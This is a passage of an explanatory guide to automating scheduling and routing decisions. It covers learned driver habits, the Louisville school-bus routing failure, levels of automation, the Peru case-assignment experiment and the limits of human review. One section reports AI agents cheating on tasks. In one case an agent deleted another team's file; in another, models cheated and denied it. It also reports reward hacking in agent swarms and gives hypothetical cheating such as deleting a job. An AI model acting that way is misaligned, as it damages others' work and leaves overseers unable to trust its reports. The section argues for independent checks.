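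They tested caps from 0 to 1 and found that allowing departures larger than about 0.15 hardly improved the tours further, however heavily they penalised missed time windows. The suggested tours were up to 4% better than the predicted ones when missed windows carried no penalty, and about 28% better at the highest penalty. By the model's own measure, a firm can get most of the benefit of optimisation while changing drivers' habits only a little.

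That conclusion depends on the network's predictions, which are less accurate for whole tours than for single stops. The network picked the driver's real next customer 79% of the time, but errors accumulate along a tour. Its complete tours were on average 0.31 away from the real ones, barely better than the 0.32 that results from always driving to the nearest customer. A cap of 0.15 therefore keeps the suggested tour close to a predicted tour that is, on average, about twice that far from the real one. No driver has yet tried the suggested tours. The Amazon data also leave out the tours that drivers were told to follow, so they can't show whether departing from instructions helps.

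CLIF departs from a habit whenever the saving exceeds the penalty, so λ must be set correctly. The Paderborn cap holds no matter how much breaking it would save, so it is safer for a firm whose drivers would ignore an unfamiliar tour.

### When the habit is a bad one

Past routes reflect whatever people did, including parking illegally and leaving awkward customers until later. Software that learns from these routes may turn those habits into rules.

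Dieter and colleagues reply that many drivers share knowledge of traffic and parking but differ in their personal preferences, so a pattern across many drivers is more likely to reflect knowledge. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, which nobody can check without records of why drivers chose their routes. The assumption is reasonable for individual quirks but fails for bad habits that drivers share. For example, if they all leave the tower block with the broken lift until last, more data will only make the pattern look more reliable.

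CLIF's designers rely on planners to review its output. The system would show them one plan with the learned rules and one without, and let them choose. But it learned those rules from the same planners' habits, so they may not notice anything wrong. The designers also intend to retrain the system every week on recent plans, including those shaped by its earlier suggestions.

A firm can do better by putting each learned pattern into words and asking someone to justify it. For example, trucks from the northern base may never go to site 7 because there is a weak bridge on the way, in which case the firm should write the rule down as a hard constraint. Or they may never have needed to go there, in which case there is no rule. If nobody can give a reason, the firm can suspend the rule for a month and compare results. These steps are easy with Arslan and Abay's zone rule and much harder with a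 neural network, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler method when the two perform about equally well.

### Louisville, August 2023

The school district of Louisville, Kentucky, introduced new bus routes computed by a company named AlphaRoute on 9 August 2023, the first day of school. The district was short of drivers and wanted to use fewer buses. It also changed its start times and school-choice rules that day. The local television station WDRB reported that some students didn't get home until nearly 10 p.m. and that the district cancelled school for a week.

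The district then commissioned an external review. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* compares the district's answers to AlphaRoute's planning questions with the figures AlphaRoute later noted beside them. The question marks are from the district's answers.

| Planning figure | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
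| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each student boarding or leaving | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, a former target | 70 minutes, or 90 for specialist "magnet" schools |

For a run with 12 stops and 50 students, the district's figures allow about 20 minutes for boarding and AlphaRoute's allow about 10. Most buses made three runs each morning, so a ten-minute shortfall on each run would add up to half an hour by the last school. Location records from the first morning fit this pattern. Buses were late for 45% of recorded arrivals at schools opening at 7:40 and 82% at schools opening at 9:40. Over the whole morning, 68% of recorded arrivals were late, though the records have gaps and may include false alarms.

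District staff told the reviewers that buses could drop students off up to 40 minutes before school, but only in exceptional cases. AlphaRoute treated 40 minutes as generally acceptable in its drafts. An optimiser will use the full allowance if that saves a bus, because nothing in the objective discourages it. A hard limit of 40 minutes with a penalty for each minute of early arrival would have come closer to what the staff meant.

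The model also left out a lot. Nobody supplied counts of the students who actually rode the buses, and one district leader told the reviewers that the district relied on "gut feeling". The routes omitted two schools, about 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools, and stops for special-education students at five schools. Some students would have had to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk to reach their stop, because the optimiser's data did not include those crossings.

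People who knew the roads found many of these faults quickly, but they saw the routes too late. The district had largely excluded its transport department from the planning. The final routes arrived around 17 July, when the district would normally have been making last corrections, and its route coordinators then worked 35 days in a row. Several days before school opened, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to run 20 to 30 minutes late.

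AlphaRoute disputes part of this account. Its chief executive said the company had delivered a final product in May and the district asked for an entirely new solution with new data in June, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). The company also said someone had added 5,000 stops after it delivered the routes, without updating the travel times. A senior district official accused the lead reviewer of "patently false" assertions, according to LPM News' *JCPS AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024), but the superintendent later accepted all the findings on transport.

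The reviewers answered that the district probably wouldn't have later cut buses to magnet schools if AlphaRoute's work had played no part in the delay. This argument is weak, since a shortage of drivers could explain the cut. But the boarding times were halved regardless of who caused the delay. And if the company is right about the extra stops, somebody changed a computed plan without recomputing it, so the timetable no longer matched the routes that drivers had to follow. Timing a few dozen real stops in the spring would have exposed the problem with the boarding times, and rerunning the timetable after every change would have kept it consistent with the routes.

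### Telling an agent the rule

Louisville's trouble came from wrong and missing conditions. When a condition is correct and hard, an optimiser can't return a plan that breaks it, because it rejects every such plan during the search. A language-model agent that has only read a rule can still break it, because the rule is just text that influences what the agent writes. The models in PlanningBench broke rules they had been given, often through wrong calculations. Han and colleagues therefore have the language model interpret requests, and use solvers and separate validators to guarantee that a drone fleet's plan is physically possible.

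Cheating to complete a task is a worse failure than miscalculating. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Most of the rates below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and the rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

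| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A dispatcher's agent may cheat more or less often than the models did in these scenarios, which are not scheduling problems. If the same rates applied to scheduling, a firm that makes 250 daily plans a year would get about two dishonest plans from the best model and more than 150 from the worst. For the repair firm, cheating might mean deleting job D so that it no longer counts as late, or adding a gas licence to Ines's record.

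Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is not a sufficient check. Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A better check is a separate program that recomputes the plan from the firm's own records. For the repair firm it would do four things:

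1. Compare the plan with the original list of jobs, and reject it if a job is missing or appears twice.
2. Look up each technician's licences in the staff records.
3. Recompute every arrival from the previous job's finishing time and the travel time on the map.
4. Add up each person's hours and compare them with the legal limit.

Suppose an agent reports that Paul will reach C at 9:15 and D at 10:00. The program calculates that he leaves C at 10:15 and needs 15 minutes to drive to D, so it corrects the arrival to 10:30 and rejects the plan. The agent can try again a fixed number of times before the problem goes to the planner. The program is short because checking a plan against rules is far easier than finding a good plan.

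The agent must not be able to edit the program or the records the program reads, or to send the vans a plan that bypasses the program. The program also has to test everything that matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

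The same program can check an optimiser's output and catch a constraint that someone coded wrongly. For this use, someone who didn't code the optimiser should write the program, working from the rule itself rather than the optimiser's code. Its figures also need an independent source, because a checker that allowed 30 seconds for each stop would have accepted Louisville's boarding times.

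## Which decisions the system may take alone

A checking program can reject a plan that breaks a rule, but it can't determine whether a permitted plan is wise. The repair firm still has to decide which plans that pass the check may go straight to the technicians and which must wait for the planner.

### Degrees of automation

A planner and scheduling software can divide the work in many ways. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest, a person does the whole job. In the middle levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest, the computer acts without involving the person.

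Four degrees of autonomy cover most scheduling and routing decisions. Suppose traffic builds up at 9:20 and the repair firm's system finds a better order for Paul's remaining jobs.

| Degree | What happens to the new route | If the planner is away from the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system displays it, and the planner changes the schedule by hand | Paul keeps the old route |
| Approval | The system sends it once the planner accepts it | Paul keeps the old route |
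| Veto | The system sends it after five minutes unless the planner stops it | Paul gets the new route |
| Acting alone | The system sends it at once and records the change | Paul gets the new route |

Approval and veto look much alike on a screen, but when no planner is at the desk, such as overnight, a system that needs approval waits, while one subject only to veto acts alone. Under either arrangement, the firm can also limit the system's authority, for example by letting it send a new route only if no customer waits more than 15 minutes beyond the promised time.

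Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended the idea to four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The repair firm might fully automate the collection of traffic data and the forecast of travel times but leave the choice of route to the planner. The researchers also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A planner who now approves routes instead of building them gets less practice at building them.

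Recent scales for language-model agents follow the same progression. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency stop. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, separates an agent's autonomy from its *action-space*, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that follows a detailed procedure but has permission to cancel appointments can do much more damage than one that plans freely but can write only to a draft schedule.

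### Setting the degree for each type of decision

A single degree of oversight for the whole system will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. If the planner must approve everything, Paul will sit in his van waiting for permission to swap two neighbouring jobs. If the system can do everything alone, it might leave somebody without heating over a weekend. Four tests help the firm choose: how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether the firm could undo it, how much time there is to decide, and whether a person knows something the system does not.

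| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Time available | What a person may know | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a technician's jobs within promised times | A few extra minutes of driving | Yes, until the technician sets off | Minutes | Little | Acting alone |
| Give a job to the other technician | A slower repair | Yes, until the technician sets off | Half an hour | Who repaired this boiler last time | Veto |
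| Postpone a job to another day | A customer without heating | Not after the customer has rearranged the day | An hour or more | That the customer is ill | Approval |
| Stop serving a distant village | Lost customers and a lost reputation | Hardly | Weeks | A great deal | Advice |

The National Research Council, which advises the American government, proposed a stricter scheme for air traffic. Its report *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommends high levels of automation for choosing actions where there is little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it would let software at most suggest a preferred action. That caution suits a job in which one error can kill hundreds of people, but a repair firm can also use the levels of automation in between.

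The firm can usually undo a decision only for a limited time. It can undo a change of technician until someone sets off, and a postponement until the customer hears of it. The system can easily extend that time by holding each message to a customer for ten minutes. The planner can then cancel a bad postponement before the message goes out, so the firm can safely let the system make more decisions alone.

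The tests can also conflict. When a technician reports a smell of gas, the stakes are high, but waiting for approval could make things worse. The manager can resolve this beforehand by approving a rule that the system immediately sends the nearest licensed technician. That way, a person has still made the important decision, with time to think about it.

Firms most easily overlook the test of whether a planner has information the system lacks, because they tend to assume that a human check must add something. Review by a planner who has only the system's map and job list adds mostly delay. But if the planner knows that the customer at B is deaf and won't hear the bell, review can improve the plan even when the stakes are small.

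### Why nobody can approve everything

Suppose a delivery company's system makes 2,000 decisions an hour, and reviewing each one properly takes 30 seconds. A single planner would have only 1.8 seconds for each decision. Reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours for every hour of operation, so the company would need 17 people working without breaks. If the system runs day and night and each reviewer works 35 hours a week, the company would need 80 reviewers, without allowing for holidays or illness.

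Even 17 reviewers would achieve little, since none of them could tell in 30 seconds whether a better plan exists. Each would see 120 decisions an hour, so if one in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer would see about one bad decision in an eight-hour shift. Few people stay alert when errors are that rare, and automation bias makes them easier to miss. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that ask for permission. On DoorDash's 20-second cycle, a reviewer who took 30 seconds would also be approving assignments that the system had already replaced.

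A rough calculation shows when approval is worth its cost. If a planner costs $36 an hour, a 30-second review costs 30 cents. Suppose one decision in 100 is bad and the planner catches half of the bad ones. Each review then prevents 0.005 bad decisions on average, so it pays only if a bad decision costs more than $60. Reordering two parcels will never cost that much, but leaving a customer without heating easily could. Counting the good decisions that the planner wrongly refuses would raise the $60 threshold.

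IMDA says that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, and recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments above a set amount. If authority limits sent 2% of the delivery company's decisions to people, there would be 40 to review each hour, and two people could spend three minutes on each.

This works only if the limits pick out the right 2%. A limit should depend on facts that separate software can check, such as the number of people affected, the length of a delay or the hours of overtime. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since an agent that has misread the problem may be just as confident.

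The limit must also cover the combined effect of many small decisions. If the repair firm lets its system move any job by up to 15 minutes, ten moves in a day can shift one job by two and a half hours, even though each move is within the limit. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change against the time it promised the customer instead of the previous plan.

### An experiment in Peru

The best evidence on what happens when software assigns work instead of managers comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA. Its legal analysts bring charges against companies, report on each case and draft the final decision. By law, a case lapses if it isn't decided within nine months of the notice of charges, a limit that can be extended once by three months. Team leaders used to assign cases to analysts. Facing a large backlog in 2023, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts and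 built an algorithm to distribute the cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, describe how the algorithm worked:

1. It divided the cases by economic sector and by whether their legal deadline fell before the end of the year. It then shuffled each pile at random and shared it out evenly among the sector's analysts.
2. For each analyst, it selected the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the time available. Mathematicians call this a *knapsack problem*, after the task of filling a bag with the most valuable things it can hold.
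3. It gave every stage of every case a start date and a finish date, using standard durations for the sector and the complexity of the case.
4. It did all this for 100 different shuffles, and the agency used the one with the most cases due to finish by 31 December.

None of these steps accounted for what each analyst was good at. The agency ran the algorithm in June 2023, before 34 of the people on its lists had been hired.

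The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in eight sectors. Within each sector, the researchers randomly chose which analysts would work from the algorithm's lists. These 56 analysts had 833 cases. For the other 39 analysts, the agency erased the algorithm's lists and asked managers to distribute the same 572 cases as they saw fit. The two groups had similar shares of complex and urgent cases. The researchers also randomly chose, in a separate draw, which cases would show the algorithm's suggested completion dates. These non-binding dates appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned and on most of the cases that the algorithm assigned.

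The researchers had registered a prediction that the algorithm would raise the share of cases finished by 31 December, but the share fell. The standard error in the table below measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Change in cases finished on time | Standard error |
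|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of managers | −5.0 points | 2.6 |
| The same, without adjusting for differences between cases and analysts | −4.3 points | 4.5 |
| Suggested dates instead of none | +4.4 points | 2.4 |
| The same, without adjusting | +3.9 points | 3.2 |

A fall of five points means about 42 fewer finished cases among the algorithm's 833. *Automated Assignment and Public Servant Productivity*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that took part, compares the fall with a control-group rate of 40%, but that is the rate for all 1,405 cases (40.4%). Analysts whose managers assigned their work finished 44.1% of their cases on time, and those with the algorithm's lists finished 37.8%.

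None of the four estimates reaches twice its standard error. The adjusted figure for the algorithm is compatible with anything from a loss of ten points to no loss. The researchers also used a computer to reassign the analysts to the two groups at random 1,000 times, and about 7% of these reassignments gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The algorithm probably reduced output, but a second experiment could well find a much smaller effect.

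Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign of a trade-off between speed and quality in the analysts' work. Fines, appeals and appeal outcomes were similar in both groups. But these figures cover only the cases that had progressed far enough to produce them, so they can't rule out a difference in the rest.

### What the managers knew

The most likely explanation is that managers gave hard cases to people who could handle them. When managers assigned the work, cases given to analysts with more than five years of legal experience, the median, were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to other analysts.

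The gap under the algorithm was 3 points, which may be due to chance. The algorithm's loss was about 9 points greater in complex cases than in simple ones, though that estimate is uncertain too.

This explanation assumes that experienced analysts finish complex cases sooner, but the researchers don't test that directly. After adjustment, experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish cases on time. Managers may have relied on qualities that years of service don't measure, such as who writes well or stays calm near a deadline.

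Two features of the trial may have inflated the managers' results. They had only 39 analysts to assign work to, so they could give each one more thought than usual. The agency also dropped nine of the 104 lists before the work began, seven of them from the managers' side. In addition, the trial covered only one half-year, when there was a backlog and many new staff, so knowing people's abilities probably mattered more than usual.

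The algorithm was also a weak comparison, since it matched people to cases almost at random. Some of what managers know can be included in the data. *Optimal Assignment of Bureaucrats*, a study of property tax collectors in a large Congolese city, used random assignments to work out which matches would raise the most revenue. The best arrangement pairs able collectors with each other and sends those teams to the households most likely to pay. An algorithm with similar measures of ability might have done better in Peru. The Peru experiment is therefore evidence against replacing managers with software that lacks their knowledge, but we can learn little from it about better-informed software.

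The suggested dates seem to have helped, and managers could still choose the analyst. When managers assigned cases, an analyst was about five percentage points more likely to finish a dated case on time than an undated one. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was close to zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that dates worked better with managers' assignments. Some of the gain may also have come from analysts doing dated cases first and delaying the others.

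The agency could have decided how much to automate by type of case. For simple cases, just over half the total, the estimated loss from the algorithm was less than one point, though the data would also fit a loss of seven points. Software might have assigned those alone while managers assigned the complex ones. Alternatively, the algorithm could propose every list and managers could change it. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test that arrangement and note that it might give different results. It would preserve the managers' knowledge only if they applied it to the lists, since a busy manager who accepted every list unchanged would get the same result as the algorithm alone.

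### Widening authority in stages

OEFA switched from managers to software in one step. The National Research Council advises introducing automation gradually, watching early experience closely and having a way to respond quickly to problems. A firm can do this by giving the system no authority at first, then adding a little at a time.

In the first stage, often called *shadow running*, planners work as before while the system makes its own decisions, which they don't see. The firm then compares the system's decisions with the planners'. Where they differ, someone has to judge which was better, because the planner may have made the mistake. Shadow running costs little and endangers nobody, but it can't show how an unused plan would have turned out. If the system would have sent Ines to B first and the planner didn't, nobody learns whether she would have found the gate locked.

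Next, the system shows planners its decisions as advice. When they reject one, they can explain why, which often reveals a rule the system is missing. But the rate of agreement becomes less informative, since planners may simply follow a suggestion they have seen. The firm should therefore compare the system's decisions with the planners' during shadow running, before anyone sees the suggestions.

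The next stages are approval, a right of veto, and action alone within narrow limits. The repair firm might limit the system to changes of up to 15 minutes, made on weekdays while the planner is at work. The manager can then extend the hours or the size of the changes, but should extend only one at a time. If both change in the same week and complaints rise, nobody will know which to reverse. The manager should also decide beforehand what would narrow the limits again, such as two missed appointments in a month, because it is harder to agree on this after a failure.

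### How many decisions without a failure are enough

Before each step, the firm needs to know whether the system fails rarely enough. A run of 3,000 decisions without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through such a run less than 5% of the time. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one decision without failing is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 3,000 in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

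After *n* decisions without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication in an operation, but only for samples of more than 30. Bringing the highest plausible rate down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

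The delivery company would collect 3,000 decisions in 90 minutes, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 48 failures a day. To show that it has fewer than one a day, it needs 144,000 decisions without a failure, which takes three days. The repair firm makes ten decisions a day, so it would need 300 working days to collect 3,000. It will have to use evidence from the supplier's other customers or keep requiring the planner's approval for longer.

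The arithmetic holds only if the decisions are independent and the chance of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Routing decisions often fail both conditions. Three thousand decisions from one dry Tuesday morning share the same map, weather and staff, so they show almost nothing about how the system will perform on a snowy Friday night. The company should spread the test over different days, seasons and depots, and count clean days as well as clean decisions.

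Unnoticed failures distort the calculation more. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long. If the delivery company's checks catch only half of all failures, the company needs 6,000 decisions with no detected failures instead of 3,000. If customers take a week to complain, this morning's decisions can't count until next week.

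A good overall result can also hide a high failure rate in a rare type of decision. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 decisions concerned gas repairs, which have the highest stakes. For those, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/30, or one failure in ten. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, applies the rule to separate groups of patients. A firm should likewise apply it to each type of decision before giving the system authority over that type.

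The rule can also overstate the risk. It gives the highest plausible failure rate, so a system with only 300 clean decisions has a limit of 1 in 100 even if it never fails. A manager who compares that limit with the planners' average of 1 in 200 might wrongly conclude that the planners are safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons, and against combining several of these limits, because the overstatement accumulates.

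Firms can also defeat the test by repeating it. If a firm starts a new count after every failure, a system that fails once in 1,000 decisions will eventually produce 3,000 clean ones in a row. A new count is justified only when the system has changed, such as after a new version of the software, a different weight or a move to another city. It is then compulsory, because the earlier decisions no longer show how the system will perform when it acts alone.

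## Monitoring the quality of decisions

Once a planning system runs on its own, most of its plans reach drivers and technicians before any planner has read them. A trial without problems doesn't guarantee good plans later, because roads, staff and customers change. The firm has to judge the plans by their results, using more than one measure.

### What to measure

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it misses |
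|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | A separate program that recomputes every plan | Rules that nobody wrote down, and plans that are legal but wasteful |
| Planned against actual times | Location records and job reports | Slack in the plan, which makes slow work look punctual, and drivers who skip breaks to keep up |
| Distance from the best plan in hindsight | An optimiser that solves yesterday's problem again with the times that actually occurred | Anything the objective leaves out |
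| Complaints | Calls, messages and refunds | People who put up with bad service or quietly leave |
| Frequency of overrides | The log of changes and refusals | Bad plans that people accept |
| Results for the worst-served | The longest waits, and the customers who have them repeatedly | Small costs spread over everybody |

The pattern of differences between planned and actual times often reveals their cause. Lateness that grows through the day, as it did on Louisville's buses, suggests that the planned durations are too short, while constant lateness from the first stop onwards suggests a late start.

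Daily figures can't show whether the same people always have the longest waits. If a driver reaches the last stop an hour late every day, the figures look the same whether that stop is always the same household or a different one each time. The firm has to follow individual customers over several weeks to see the difference. Comparing groups of customers requires further methods, which belong in the discussion of bias.

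### Bad decisions and bad luck

Suppose a driver's trip over a bridge takes 20 minutes on 95% of mornings and an hour on the other 5%, when there is an accident. The ring road always takes 27 minutes. The bridge averages 22 minutes, so a system that minimises average travel time should choose it. On the morning of an accident, the trip takes 33 minutes longer than it would have on the ring road, but the decision was still right because nobody could have known about the accident in advance.

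The firm can't check its estimate of a 5% chance of an accident on the bridge from one morning, but it can from a hundred. If accidents block the bridge on 25 of those mornings, the average trip over it takes 30 minutes and the ring road is better. A true rate of 5% would almost never produce that many accidents, so the firm should correct the estimate.

To tell a poor decision from bad luck on an ordinary day, the firm needs a copy of everything the system had when it made the plan, including the map, forecasts, staff list and weights. An analyst can then give the optimiser the same information and several hours instead of a few seconds. If it finds a plan that would have looked better that morning, the system made a poor decision. If it doesn't, the loss came from something missing from the data. This could be a fault in the firm's data, such as a road closure that the city had announced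 the evening before, or bad luck, such as an accident at 9:20.

For a large fleet, even several hours may not be enough to find the best plan in hindsight. A lower limit on the driving time, like the one in the proof of the Korean walking tour, is still useful. If drivers spent 1,000 hours on the road and no plan could have taken fewer than 940, better planning could have saved at most 6%.

### An alarm, step by step

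A parcel company's system produces 500 route plans a day, and drivers and planners normally override 8% of them, or 40. The daily rate would vary even if nothing changed. If every plan has the same independent chance *p* of an override, the standard error of the rate over *n* plans is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

Three standard errors above 8% is about 11.6%, so the alarm goes off at 59 overrides. Chance alone would set it off about once every year and a half.

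One Tuesday the count is 65, or 13%. An analyst could proceed like this:

1. Check the count. A new version of the drivers' app may record every swapped stop as an override, which would raise the rate without any change in the plans.
2. Split the total by depot, hour, person and stated reason. Suppose the northern depot has 30 overrides on 100 plans and the other depots have 35 on 400. The other depots' rate is 8.75%, which is normal, so the search can concentrate on the north.
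3. Compare the other measures. If late arrivals have risen at the northern depot too, the plans have probably become worse. If nothing else has changed, the cause may lie with the people.
4. Limit the damage. The company can require a planner's approval for the northern routes until the analyst finds the cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Wrong input, such as a closed bridge that the map shows as open | Overrides on the same few streets |
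| New weight, constraint or software version | A sudden rise at every depot that received the change |
| Learned forecasts that no longer fit | Forecast errors that have grown for weeks |
| Unusual day, such as heavy snow | A rise in every measure that disappears with the snow |
| New staff or a new instruction | Overrides by a few people, or from one shift |
| Drivers' objections to the workload | Reasons that mention breaks and hours, not roads |

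The rate can't show whether the drivers and planners were right to override, since that takes a comparison of outcomes.

The 11.6% limit is also right only if overrides are independent, and they often aren't, because one closed bridge can cause thirty overrides. The company should therefore base the limit on how much its own daily override rate has varied. If the standard deviation of past daily rates is 2 percentage points instead of 1.2, the limit should be 14%.

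An unusually low override rate is also worth investigating. A count of 21 or fewer is more than three standard errors below normal, and means either that the plans have improved or that people have stopped checking them.

A daily alarm is slow to catch a small, lasting change. If the true rate rose to 10%, the daily alarm would go off on about one day in ten. Three standard errors is only 1.4 points over a week's 3,500 plans, so a weekly alarm set at 9.4% would catch the same rise in almost nine weeks out of ten. But adding alarms also adds false alarms. Six measures at 20 depots make 120 checks a day, which would produce about one false alarm a week even with limits of three standard errors.

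### Why reviewers miss errors

People still have to read some plans, both in routine samples and after alarms. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against expecting too much of these reviewers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment, that operators have real authority to decide, and that explanations help them catch errors. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in medicine and recruitment, so it applies to planners only by analogy.

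*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table's last two columns cover scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

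| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | Same scans with the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. In the second, it completely protected the most experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 readings of such scans, so the mammography result is more reliable. Three wrong suggestions in ten is also far more than a firm would tolerate from a planning system. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but reviewers would probably be even less prepared for each one.

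The EDPS cites another experiment as evidence that simple explanations can encourage overreliance. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and twelve with simulated machine advice, a third of it wrong. Five experts had scored the possible drugs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

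| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with a short list of the patient's features behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong advice clearly did harm. The evidence about explanations is weaker than the EDPS suggests, because clinicians given wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.298, and the difference between that and 0.262 is within the margins of error. The experiment does show that explanations didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians also gained little from correct advice, although they would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation. Their confidence hardly changed, from 3.67 out of 5 without advice to 3.62 with wrong advice, so a firm can't find its planners' mistakes by asking how sure they are.

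The largest of these experiments, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group decided alone, another had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Although the researchers warned the third group that relying on its model might lead to discrimination, the professionals followed the two models equally often.

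Inattention may not be the whole reason. The researchers paid participants based on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the discriminatory model was the more accurate of the two. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A warning about a system's faults is therefore a poor substitute for an instruction. For example, a planner can follow "add 20 minutes to every job in a building less than a year old" without having to guess how to act on "forecasts for new buildings are unreliable".

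None of these experiments tested people who had spent months watching a system that is nearly always right. The EDPS says it is well documented that people become less vigilant under those conditions. It gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone.

Paying attention doesn't help overseers if their job leaves them no room to act on what they notice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear rules for making changes. Some managers also discouraged or forbade changes.

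### Samples and planted errors

An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Careful officers would also agree with a good system most of the time, so this figure doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations. That would require evidence of what they did when the system was wrong.

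Planners can check the quality of automated decisions by reading a sample of plans afterwards. If a fault affects one plan in 100 and planners read 25 random plans a day, they have a 22% chance of seeing it on a given day and an 83% chance within a week. The EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after they have caused harm, and that people affected by decisions outside the sample may have no remedy. It recommends sampling high-risk and low-confidence decisions more heavily. But the company should keep part of the sample random, because a sample of only high-risk and low-confidence plans can't show how common errors are among the rest.

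A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in the plans they check. Security staff who screen X-ray images already use software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows them whether they noticed. A parcel company could add 40 faulty plans to a month's reviews, such as routes with impossible arrival times, and remove them before the vans leave. If reviewers catch 30, they catch about 75% of such errors. If they also found 12 real errors that month, there were probably about 16 in total, and about four went out undetected. The estimate is rough with only 40 tests, and it is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

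### When oversight wears people down

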